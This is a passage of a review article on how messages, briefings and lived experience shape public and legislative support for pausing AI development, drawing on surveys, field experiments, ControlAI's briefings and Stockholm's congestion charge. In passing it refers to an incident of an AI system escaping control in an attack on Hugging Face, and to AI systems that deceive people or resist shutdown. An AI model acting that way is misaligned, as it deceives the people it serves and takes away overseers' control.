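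The experiments measured beliefs soon after people read a few headlines, so the effect may have faded quickly. They also can't show whether extinction warnings crowd out other subjects in government. A voter can worry about extinction and deepfakes at the same time, but a committee that spends a month on one has less time for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, raises the same doubt about funding and regulators' attention.

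Extinction messages do badly when people have to choose which message would make them act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, people saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

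Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last. However, the detailed results show that 18- to 24-year-olds ranked existential risk fourth of the six, which contradicts the abstract's claim that it did worst in every demographic group. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

This result is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's, because a ranking does not measure how much a message persuades. Each question produced one winner and one loser, so a theme had to finish last even if all six would have changed people's minds. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group to show what people would have thought without any message. They also ran their test nine months before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, when it was easier to dismiss an AI system escaping control as fiction.

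What people say would make them act is also an uncertain guide to what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that talking with an AI model increased the share of people who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but the conversations that changed attitudes most did not reliably change behaviour most. There is also reason for caution about jobs, the winning theme. In Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups, people cared about losing their jobs to AI but seldom connected this with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

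Even a successful message about jobs or children may not lead to a pause. A parent who fears that a chatbot will harm her child might be content with age limits, and a worker might want better unemployment benefits. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about everyday harms will lead to broader laws that also reduce catastrophic risks. They list audits and testing before release among these measures, but not a halt to training. They accept that such campaigns could instead win only parental controls.

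### Which audiences are easiest to reach?

Trippenbach and colleagues also describe groups of people they consider especially receptive, based on a separate survey rather than the message test. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, where two of them work, surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. A statistical model sorted the respondents into 20 segments by their attitudes. The foundation chose five whose members were more worried than average about AI or its effect on their jobs, and more likely to take civic action.

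The paper concentrates on two of these groups. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI heavily, often have mid-level office jobs and fear that AI will soon do most of their work. "World Guardians" are older, richer and more worried about society than about their own jobs, and 60% of them think there is too little regulation of AI. Both groups vote, which makes them attractive to a campaign. But the foundation did not test the 18 messages on either group, so the claim that they are the easiest to mobilise is a prediction.

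*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) divides the public differently, sorting US adults into four groups. The two largest are "Concerned Pragmatists" (42.8%) and "Extreme Alarm" (29.1%). This study didn't test messages either. The alarmed group might welcome a pause and the pragmatists might prefer safety rules, but a survey would need to check this.

### A real incident and chief executives' warnings

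*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes the results of focus groups that the research firm Engagious ran in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial while listening to a script to record their reactions from moment to moment.

The argument in the July script was that people should fear catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change made the script considerably more persuasive, and that future catastrophes seemed plausible to people who would otherwise have dismissed such warnings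 as scaremongering.

The incident may well have been more convincing than the warnings, but Engagious changed other things between July and August. The new script admitted that AI risk sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. Timing may also have affected the responses, and Engagious does not say it assigned people to the July and August groups at random. It does not report the number of participants, any scores or who the client was. A proper test would show the incident to half of a large sample and the executives' warnings to the other half in the same week.

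Conservatives in these groups were more willing to accept specific measures than "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some conservative men also asked what would restrain China if the United States restrained itself, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. This suggests a campaign for a pause might do better with conservatives by describing who would check on China than by asking them to trust a new department.

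### What a Harvard audience learned in an hour

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the danger from superintelligence. He spoke for about 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event.

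Survey respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The mean estimate rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 respondents, 29 moved up, six moved down and 54 did not change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change. People chose from ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so a few people moving up one range could shift the median by 20 points.

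| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their estimates the most, as would be expected if the arguments were new to them. The result for experts is based on only two people and could easily be due to chance. The event also had no control group, and the comparison leaves out about half of the roughly 180 attendees. Although the survey was anonymous, some respondents may have raised their estimates because they had just listened to Soares for an hour and knew what he hoped to hear.

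This audience was also unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll that used the same wording. An hour of argument might have a larger effect on people who had never considered the subject, or no effect on people who would not choose to attend.

### From worry to support for a pause

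People who become more worried about AI will support a pause only if they also believe that government can reduce the danger and that a pause would do so better than audits or licences. Someone might leave the Harvard event thinking the risk is 70% but conclude that nothing can stop it. Someone else might want the most careful lab to win the race.

People can also support restrictions without accepting the most frightening argument for them. Engagious tested six measures, including government safety tests, compulsory incident reports and a way to switch AI off in a crisis. Participants in the July groups supported them whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. A campaign for ordinary safety rules may therefore not need to convince anyone that extinction is likely. Engagious did not test support for a pause, which has greater drawbacks and may need a stronger justification.

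The table lists the outcome in each AI test that comes closest to support for a pause, and who ran the test.

| Test | Closest outcome to support for a pause | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Support for AI policies and for a petition on responsible AI, not reported in the main article | Two University of Zurich political scientists |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Which message people thought would make them act | Staff of the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State |
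| Engagious | Support for six regulations | A research firm that names no client |
| Kestin and Soares | Agreement that extinction risk should be a global priority | The event's moderator and its speaker |

For *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson had 100 people each read one of four short texts about AI's dangers, and 81% said the reading had made them more supportive of federal regulation of AI. The pilot had no control group, and 20 of the participants were his friends and relatives. He also asked people to judge how much the text had changed their views, which invites them to say that it had. A story about gradually losing control of AI scored highest, but the differences between the four texts could have been due to chance.

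Wilson spent $125.71 recruiting the other 80 people. He wrote up the pilot to argue for a mass movement that would slow AI, so he wanted to find that such texts work. Trippenbach and colleagues, whose paper names no funder, also want to mobilise the public, and Soares had a book to promote. A campaigner is less likely than a neutral researcher to publish a test in which every message failed, though this doesn't make their results wrong. Hoes and Gilardi published the plan for their main analyses in advance, which makes it harder to report only the convenient ones.

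A simple experiment could test which messages raise support for a pause. Researchers could randomly assign people to read an argument for a pause, a warning about extinction that proposed no policy, or something unrelated. They would then ask everyone to choose between a pause, compulsory safety standards and no new rules. If the warning raised fear but moved people only towards standards, campaigners would know that fear alone was not enough to win support for a pause.

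### How well do opponents' messages work?

The public will also hear from opponents of a pause. Engagious played its participants a script presenting AI optimists' claims that the technology would bring longer lives, more food and a stronger economy. Participants did not believe many of these claims, and they rejected the idea of AI as an endlessly patient tutor for children. But Engagious tested only one such script and described its arguments as weak. It also apparently left out what may be opponents' best argument, that China would take the lead.

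Optimistic messages did better in an experiment reported in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025). The researchers showed 2,142 Americans positive or negative information about AI's environmental effects. The positive information reduced support for regulation and increased support for government subsidies to adopt AI. This result matters because the environment is one of the industry's weaker subjects, given public anger about data centres' use of electricity and water.

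Counterarguments can also reverse the effect of a warning. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes surveys in which participants estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, read an argument that AI is dangerous and estimated it again. In the first survey, counterarguments appeared under each argument, and participants were much more likely to lower their estimates than to raise them. Many of them said they found the argument fairly compelling. When the researchers removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall.

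This is a problem for every test in which people hear only one side. A message that raises concern in a survey might have no effect in an election campaign, or might even reduce concern. The Harvard audience heard counterarguments and still became more worried on average, but Soares was there to answer them.

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey presented regulations alongside arguments against them, and voters still overwhelmingly chose compulsory standards over no regulation. Everyone saw the counterarguments, so the survey can't show how many people would have answered differently without them. Voters also preferred standards to a temporary ban on more powerful systems, so opponents of a pause may not need to convince people that AI is safe if they can convince them that standards would be enough.

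### Who should deliver the message?

Who delivers a message can affect how persuasive it is, but the Swayable experiments give little support to any general rule about which messengers work best, since the type of messenger did not reliably predict which advertisements worked. In theory, an expert could persuade by seeming well informed, an ordinary person by seeming honest, and a member of the audience's own party by seeming to share its interests.

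Chief executives of AI companies may still be a special case as messengers. In the Seismic Foundation's survey, 42% of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. Listeners who distrust Altman can treat his warning as advertising, and those who trust him may ask why he is still building the technology. However, in Zhang and Dafoe's arms-race experiment, the article quoting Musk had an effect and the one quoting Hawking did not, so a businessman is not always a less effective messenger than a scientist.

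It is unclear whether the conservatives in the Engagious groups objected to the executives or just wanted evidence. Researchers could find out by giving people the same account of the Hugging Face attack but attributing it to Altman, a Republican senator, a retired general or no one. If the senator's version persuaded conservatives most, they would seem to care who is speaking, but if all four versions worked equally well, the event itself would be persuasive enough.

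### Will Trump's opposition split opinion by party?

A party cue is information about where a party or its leaders stand. It differs from an argument because a voter can adopt the position without hearing any reason for it. Coppock treats group cues separately from persuasive information, and they can push people apart. In his example, a progressive woman hears her uncle defend Trump's border wall over dinner. She may accept some of his points about border security but end up disliking the wall more than before, because she associates it with the kind of people who want it.

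Trump's stance on a policy can strongly influence Republicans' views of it. The political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope (2019) told some Americans that Trump supported a liberal policy and others that he supported a conservative one. Republicans tended to move towards whichever position they were told he held, especially those who knew little about politics. A pause in AI training is technical and new, so many voters have little else to base an opinion on.

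A hypothetical example shows how a cue differs from an argument. In Politico's September poll, 44% of Trump voters and 58% of Harris voters chose a pause, a gap of 14 points. If an argument raised support by four points in both groups, the gap would stay the same. If the cue of Trump's opposition lowered support among his voters by ten points and raised it among Harris's by five, the gap would roughly double to 29 points, although support across the two groups together would fall by only two or three points.

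Parties had not divided sharply over AI by early 2026. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI had not become strongly polarising. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found in a survey about EU rules that support was linked mainly to whether people thought existing rules went far enough, and less directly to ideology. That study shows only correlations between opinions, and Europeans had not heard a leader like Trump call the danger a hoax.

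In a February and March survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans in the United States worried about losing work to AI. A campaign about jobs might therefore appeal more to Democrats from the start.

Republican voters also hear from people who disagree with Trump. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed the call for a superintelligence ban, Senator Josh Hawley wants federal tests, and Musk endorsed a slower pace. Most Republicans opposed a data centre in their own community even though Trump praised the industry. However, residents can hear a data centre and see their electricity bills, while very few people have direct experience of a training run.

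The public therefore seems likely to split by party over a pause if Trump keeps attacking the idea and Democrats adopt it, as Ansari asked them to do after the midterms. Opinion on audits or shutdown powers may divide less, because Republicans in Congress have helped write the bills proposing them. Campaigners who want to limit the split have more reason to recruit Republican messengers than to improve their arguments, but no published experiment appears to have tested whether a Republican's support for a pause can offset a president's opposition.

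## What persuades legislators and their staff?

Emails about AI get more attention from legislators when they contain a story or expert information, and legislators who learn what their constituents want sometimes vote differently. But researchers have tested these effects only with webinars, meetings and inexpensive policies, not with anything like a pause. The campaign group ControlAI has briefed hundreds of lawmakers on the danger from superintelligence, and about half of the British ones it met later signed its statement. Nobody knows how many of them the briefings persuaded, because some might have signed anyway.

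The better evidence comes from field experiments, in which researchers randomly choose which officials receive a message or an offer, then record what those officials do in their ordinary work.

### Emails about AI

The main field experiment on AI took place in late 2021, about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with a think tank to email one of six messages, chosen at random, to each of more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States. Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition software. Others gave expert information and a fact sheet. The messages also emphasised either economic competition or ethics, while a comparison group learned only about the think tank.

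The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone clicked on the material offered, or registered for or attended a webinar for legislators. Expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, compared with the think tank's background information. These are relative increases, so if 5% of the comparison offices had engaged, for example, a 34% increase would mean that 6.7% of the offices offered a story did.

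*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that ethical messages did as well as economic ones, regardless of party. Offices engaged more in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. They seem to have been most interested where the subject was new and they had time to read about it.

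Stories may help on other subjects too. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes five randomised trials of emails about substance use, though the researchers wrote only to lawmakers who already championed the issue. A campaign for a pause would also have to interest lawmakers who don't already champion one.

A click is weak evidence of what an official believes. An aide might open a fact sheet to argue with it, and a legislator can attend a webinar without committing to anything. The finding of no party difference may also be out of date. Schiff later surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states for *How New Issues Become Polarized*, because developments since the early, apparently bipartisan laws had raised doubts about whether the parties would keep agreeing.

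### Constituents' opinions and a vote in New Mexico

Daniel Butler and David Nickerson (2011) tested whether learning constituents' opinions changes how legislators vote. In the summer of 2008, they surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special session of the legislature. They then gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents' opinions.

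The experiment suggests that some politicians misjudge what their constituents want, as surveys of politicians have also found, and that correcting the mistake can change a vote. The results would have made no difference to legislators who already knew what their voters wanted or did not care.

Still, half of New Mexico's legislature is only a few dozen people, and they voted in a single session. They were also unpaid and had little staff, so a poll of their district may have been more useful to them than it would be to a member of Congress.

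Legislators who received the results may have discussed them with colleagues who had not. If this changed the colleagues' votes too, the difference between the two groups would understate the effect. *Information Spillovers* (Coppock, 2014) estimated that the full effect was nearly twice as large as Butler and Nickerson had reported, but Coppock (2016) found a coding error in that analysis, so the size of any spillover is uncertain.

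Campaigners could give members of Congress district polls on a pause, but the level of support shown would depend largely on the question asked. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, most voters preferred a temporary ban to no regulation, but few preferred it to mandatory standards. A legislator who wanted to follow her voters might support a pause after seeing the first result and oppose it after seeing the second. The New Mexico finding suggests that accurate polling can influence legislators, but polling on AI could move them towards mandatory standards as easily as towards a pause.

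### Research findings and Brazilian mayors

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran two experiments involving 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In the first, mayors were willing to pay for the results of policy evaluations and changed their beliefs after seeing them. They valued studies with larger samples more, but did not distinguish between studies in rich and poor countries.

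The second experiment tested whether research changed policy. The researchers invited mayors to a session at the annual convention of Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities. Those who came heard a presentation on letters reminding people to pay their taxes, and received a printed summary. Columbia Business School reports that officials who attended were 33% more likely to be using such letters 15 to 24 months later. Hjort and colleagues put the increase at 10 percentage points. Together, the two figures imply a rise from about 30% to 40%.

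That is a large and lasting effect for one conference session. But reminder letters are cheap, bring in money and threaten no powerful industry, and a mayor can introduce them without persuading a president or a foreign government. The mayors also heard evidence that the letters worked. No similar evidence exists for an AI pause, because no country has tried one, so a briefing for legislators can only argue by analogy or explain why the danger makes a pause worthwhile.

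### Donors and meetings

Campaigners need to get a meeting with a legislator before they can brief them. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) tested whether donors find this easier. The campaigning organisation CREDO asked 191 congressional offices to meet local CREDO members who had donated to political campaigns. It told a random selection of the offices that these members were donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents.

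Members of Congress and their senior aides made themselves available for meetings three to four times as often when they knew the visitors were donors. Only 2.4% of offices offered a meeting with the member or chief of staff to visitors they believed to be ordinary constituents, according to a report carried by Election Law Blog.

The experiment doesn't show why donors got better access. ThinkProgress' *Campaign donations buy politicians, according to science* notes that officials might have wanted money, or might have expected donors to be better informed or more likely to vote. Kalla and Broockman think big donors probably get even better access, because the visitors in the experiment were not rich people whom the offices already knew.

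Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent public-records requests to municipalities in five US states and found no evidence that officials treated donors better (*Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*). But the law requires officials to answer such requests, whereas members of Congress can choose whom to meet.

The congressional result matters for a pause because AI companies and their investors can donate far more than most pause campaigners. But Kalla and Broockman measured who got meetings, and a chief of staff can meet with donors and still refuse what they ask for.

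### Do briefings change legislators' positions?

Adam Zelizer, a political scientist, tested whether briefings affect legislators' positions in a Southern state legislature. He worked for a caucus, a group of legislators with a shared interest, and met about 75 legislators. According to Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he prepared briefings on 16 real bills and gave each legislator four of them, chosen at random. On average, he briefed about 19 legislators on each bill and did not brief the other 56, so he could compare the two groups' positions on the same bill. In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) concluded that such information affects the positions legislators take.

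By contrast, *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) later found no effect from lobbying in any of four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. The experiments could have missed small effects because a state legislature has few members to study.

The difference may be because Zelizer briefed legislators on behalf of a caucus of their colleagues, while a lobbyist represents an outside interest. A legislator with little time may trust a summary from an insider but suspect that a lobbyist has left something out. If so, a sympathetic colleague or a committee's staff might win more support for a pause than a campaign group could. However, no experiment has compared insider briefings with lobbying on the same bill, and the bills' subjects or the presenters' skill could also explain the results.

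### What the outcomes have in common with a vote for a pause

The experiments measured very different actions, and most of these actions cost an official much less than a vote for a pause would.

| Experiment | What officials did | What it required of them |
|---|---|---|
| Schiff and Schiff | Clicked on a link, or registered for or attended a webinar | Some of a legislator's or aide's time |
| Kalla and Broockman | Offered a meeting with a senior person | Some of that person's time |
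| Hjort and colleagues | Used letters to remind taxpayers to pay | Staff time and postage, with extra revenue likely |
| Butler and Nickerson | Voted on the governor's spending proposals | A public position that others could hold against them |

The New Mexico vote is the closest comparison to a vote in Congress on AI, but it was about spending, which legislators vote on all the time and can mostly reverse in the next budget. A member of Congress who voted for a pause would be supporting an unfamiliar policy against the wishes of the president and several of the country's most valuable companies.

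### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI has published more detail about its lawmaker briefings than most campaign groups have about theirs. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 introductory briefings that García Martínez gave between September 2024 and February 2026. She met a parliamentarian, in person or online, in 126 of them and only staff in the other 14. Of the people briefed, 42% were MPs, 35% were members of the House of Lords and 22% sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures.

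By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings and 125 parliamentarians had signed its statement (lgonza, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*). Of those who had not supported the campaign before their meeting, 48.5% signed. In July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) described Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the Lords, as leading the push in Westminster through ControlAI.

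The statement repeats experts' warning that AI could cause human extinction, adds that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and asks for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". It doesn't endorse a pause or a ban on superintelligence, so a parliamentarian who wants compulsory audits could sign it and still vote against a halt. García Martínez says some supporters later called publicly for a prohibition, but the figure of 125 doesn't show how many did.

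Getting so many politicians to sign was still an achievement. The first MPs and staff to see ControlAI's statement predicted that nobody would sign something containing the word "extinction". The first ten signatures were hard to get. García Martínez says that after 40 or 50, supporters began introducing colleagues to the campaign and meetings became easier to arrange.

Lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and calls it one of the fastest at gaining parliamentarians' support. One of the eight, Zero Hour, gained the support of about 45 parliamentarians a year for a climate bill. ControlAI's rate was about 94 a year if its campaign began in December 2024, as lgonza assumes, or 75 if it began that September, as García Martínez says. Both rates are higher than Zero Hour's, but the campaigns asked for different commitments. Members of a group that ControlAI staff helped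 to found wrote the comparison, and they disclose this connection.

Some of the MPs who signed ControlAI's statement also co-sponsored an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill. The amendment, which had eleven co-sponsors, would let a minister order the shutdown of AI systems or data centres in an emergency. At most about a quarter of the MPs who had signed the statement co-sponsored it, although campaigners don't normally ask every supporter to do so.

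### Why half of those briefed might have signed anyway

The parliamentarians who agreed to meet ControlAI were probably more interested in the danger than those who ignored its invitations. Suppose that 100 of Westminster's roughly 1,400 members were already worried about superintelligence, and that 80 of them accepted a meeting, along with 80 of the 1,300 who were not worried. If the 80 worried members signed and no one else did, half of the 160 people briefed would have signed without the briefings changing anyone's mind.

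That is an extreme case. By contrast, Andrea (2026) says in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that the group's staff often meet lawmakers who have never heard of the risk and who leave the meeting as supporters. The briefings may also have helped without changing anyone's beliefs, by giving MPs who were already worried a statement to sign. But finding sympathetic lawmakers is easier than persuading sceptical ones, and a campaign that relies on finding them will eventually have no more to find.

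Other factors could also have led parliamentarians to sign. García Martínez herself mentions the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development. Some parliamentarians signed without a meeting, and lgonza attributes perhaps five to ten signatures to emails from constituents.

Because three staff members can't brief every lawmaker at once, ControlAI could choose at random which ones to invite first, then measure its effect by comparing the two groups' public positions before inviting the rest. The comparison would have to include invited lawmakers who refused to meet, since leaving them out would overrepresent the most interested lawmakers in the first group. Supporters who recruited colleagues from the second group would make the comparison less reliable, as conversations between legislators may have done in New Mexico.

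### The American campaign

In the United States, ControlAI has briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. Lgonza's spring 2026 breakdown lists 18 members of Congress, about 3% of the total, and staff in more than 90 congressional offices. The group asks them to support a global prohibition on superintelligence. It does not support data-centre moratoriums because it thinks they fail to address the extinction risk. ControlAI's US figures cover briefings and messages, not signatures, so there is no US equivalent of the 48.5%.

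The British result might not carry over to Congress anyway. More than a third of the people García Martínez briefed were in the House of Lords, whose members never face election. A member of Congress who signs something controversial may have to defend it to voters, donors and party leaders within two years.

ControlAI has also helped people send more than 195,000 messages to their elected officials. By January 2026, Andrea had counted over 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers from about 30,000 people, or about five each. Congressional staff tend to discount mass campaigns that advocacy groups organise online and pay more attention to constituents who could affect the next election, so one letter from a local employer may have more influence than many identical emails.

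Public events have also made it harder to tell whether the briefings caused any change in Congress. In September 2026, dozens of members put forward proposals on AI after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, said most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time. Earlier briefings may have prepared some members to take the warning seriously, but members who had never been briefed could also see it.

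### Lobbying by AI companies

AI companies get much more access to British ministers than ControlAI does. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters in official disclosures covering the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. Google and its AI lab DeepMind had 37 meetings at the technology department, while all groups outside the industry had 28 combined. This matters for a pause because ministers largely decide which bills pass, and most of the people ControlAI briefed were not ministers.

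According to an advocate whom García Martínez quotes, four companies employed 299 federal lobbyists in Washington in 2024: 126 at Amazon, 90 at Alphabet, 65 at Meta and 18 at OpenAI. Like ControlAI's figures, such figures measure effort and access but can't show whether a minister or senator changed position. Many of the meetings and lobbyists probably also dealt with taxes, copyright or government contracts, so counting them all as opposition to a pause would be wrong.

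Some of the companies' lobbying favours regulation. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI emailed congressional offices and urged them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. A legislator who has just become worried about AI may find that request easier to accept than a halt. Campaigners for a pause therefore have to compete with companies that agree AI is dangerous but propose a less drastic response.

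### What this means for a pause

The evidence suggests that getting lawmakers to listen is the easier part. Many know little about how AI works. García Martínez found that parliamentarians were surprised to learn that AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down were not programmed to do so. A briefing can fill such gaps, and Schiff and Schiff's results suggest that a story would hold lawmakers' attention about as well as technical information.

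Giving lawmakers something to do with the information is harder. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" A Brazilian mayor who liked the reminder letters could send them, but a single MP or member of Congress can't pause AI. She can co-sponsor a bill, question a minister or ask for a hearing, so campaigners have reason to request one of these instead of agreement with a general warning. Sanders did something similar in September, when he held an expert briefing for colleagues the week before he and Casar introduced their bill, according to an Associated Press story on Boston 25 News.

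District polls could help once a bill is close to a vote, if they describe the choice legislators face. They would be most useful to a member who wrongly believes her constituents oppose a pause. A member who expects voters to favour a pause but care more about prices would learn little from such a poll.

No experiment has shown what happens when a campaign group and an AI company brief the same legislator, or when her party's leader opposes the policy. Both would be likely in any serious attempt to pass a pause. Researchers have also done little to test whether legislators hold back because they think they would be alone. García Martínez's account of the first ten signatures suggests that some do. If so, a list of colleagues willing to vote for a pause might persuade them more than another briefing about the danger.

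## How do unfamiliar restrictions come to be accepted?

People often oppose a restriction until they have lived with it. About a third of people in the Stockholm area supported a charge on driving into the city just before it began in 2006, and about two-thirds supported it within two years. But voters in Gothenburg, Sweden's second city, rejected their charge after paying it for more than a year. Attempts to halt dangerous technologies have also had mixed results. Biologists voluntarily stopped some genetic experiments for seven months, while a popular campaign to freeze nuclear arsenals won a vote in the US House of Representatives but didn't bring about a freeze.

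### Status quo bias

Status quo bias is a preference for an arrangement because it is already in place. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) measured it in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* by giving imaginary decisions to 486 students, mostly at business school. In one, students had to choose how to invest an inheritance. Some read that the inheritance was cash, while others read that much of it was already in one of the investments and that switching would cost almost nothing. For most of the options tested, students were more likely to choose an option when it was already in place.

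Let *N* be the share of people who choose an option when nothing is in place yet. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found that these formulas fitted their results best:

- Share choosing the option when it is already in place: 0.17 + 0.83*N*
- Share choosing it when something else is in place: 0.83*N*

Suppose 55% of voters would choose an AI pause over continued development if neither were already happening. While labs are building, the second formula predicts 46% support for a pause, so it loses. Once a pause is in force, the first formula predicts 63% support for it, so an attempt to repeal it fails, even though voters' underlying preferences haven't changed.

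These exact numbers are unlikely to hold in politics. The students made unpaid choices about imaginary problems, and Samuelson and Zeckhauser call their election example a metaphor. The bias was also weaker when people strongly preferred one option. Later researchers repeated four of the decisions and found the bias in all but the choice of a car's colour.

This bias could help either side of the AI debate. The law now allows labs to train more powerful models, so an opponent of a pause could describe it as a new government power. But a pause would also leave people with the models they already use, while further training would change their daily lives, so a campaigner for a pause could describe it as keeping things as they are. No published experiment appears to have compared the two descriptions.

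The bias can also affect the details of a law. In another of the decisions, students divided water between a town and its farmers during a drought. They gave the town an average of 153,000 acre-feet when the previous commissioner had given it 100,000, and 200,000 when he had given it 300,000. If Congress set a pause threshold of 10^25 operations, as the Sanders and Casar bill would, later officials might stay close to that figure even though the bill lets them change it every year.

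### The Stockholm congestion charge

Before the 2002 election, Stockholm's Social Democratic mayor promised not to introduce road tolls. The mayor broke that promise after the Green Party made a trial of tolls a condition of supporting a Social Democratic national government. In the press, 39% of articles about the tolls were negative and 3% were positive.

The trial started in January 2006. On weekdays, drivers paid roughly one to two euros each time they crossed a ring around the inner city, with the highest prices at rush hour. Traffic across the ring fell by about 22%, and congestion fell by 30% to 50%. Positive newspaper articles soon outnumbered negative ones.

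*The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) compared six surveys that asked people how they would vote in a referendum on the charge. The table adds the referendum itself and a later poll from *The Swedish Congestion Charges* (Börjesson and Kristoffersson, 2017). The survey percentages up to 2011 leave out people who answered "don't know".

| Date | State of the charge | Support |
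|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Trial planned | 43% |
| 2005 | Trial about to start | 34% |
| April 2006 | Fourth month of the trial | 53% |
| September 2006 | Referendum, with the charge switched off | 53% |
| December 2007 | Charge back in force | 65% |
| 2010 | In force | 67% |
| 2011 | In force | 68% |
| 2013 | In force | Over 70% |

Some surveys covered the whole county and others only the city. City residents were about three points more favourable, which is far too little to explain a rise of more than 30 points.

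Parties that had opposed the charge won the 2006 elections, but they had promised to respect the referendum, so they brought the charge back. They then agreed to spend its revenue on a new road around the city. By 2013, the same parties were planning to raise the charge.

### Why did support rise?

Eliasson's surveys contradict the usual explanation that people came to accept the congestion charge because it worked better than they expected. The share of people who thought the charge reduced congestion rose only a little in 2006 and was back near its 2004 level by 2011, while support stayed high. Even among people who thought the charge had no effect on congestion, support more than tripled from its lowest point.

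Support may also have risen because paying the charge was less unpleasant than people had feared. Among car owners who often paid it, support rose from 15% to 53%. Drivers also adapted without much effort, since they did not notice about three-quarters of their own reduction in car trips. But support also rose among people without a car, who had nothing to pay.

Status quo bias would explain why support rose in every group. Before the congestion charge, people compared a new cost with the time they would save. Afterwards, they compared the money they would save if it were removed with the time they would lose, and people usually care more about losses than gains of the same size. In Samuelson and Zeckhauser's study of the same bias, students in an old office valued a better one at about 10% of the rent, while students already in the better office wanted a rent cut of about 22% to leave it.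 Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2016) concluded in *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing* that status quo bias was the main reason opinion improved in Gothenburg, and that none of the improvement came from unexpectedly large benefits.

Eliasson puts more weight on what people associated Stockholm's congestion charge with. Few people start with a view on road pricing, so they base one on their views about a subject they know, such as taxes or the environment. During the campaign, both sides made the charge a moral question, and support fell most among car owners who would not have to pay. After the referendum, the charge had democratic approval and paid for a road, which signalled to motorists that driving was acceptable. The charge then became an ordinary technical matter, like a speed limit.

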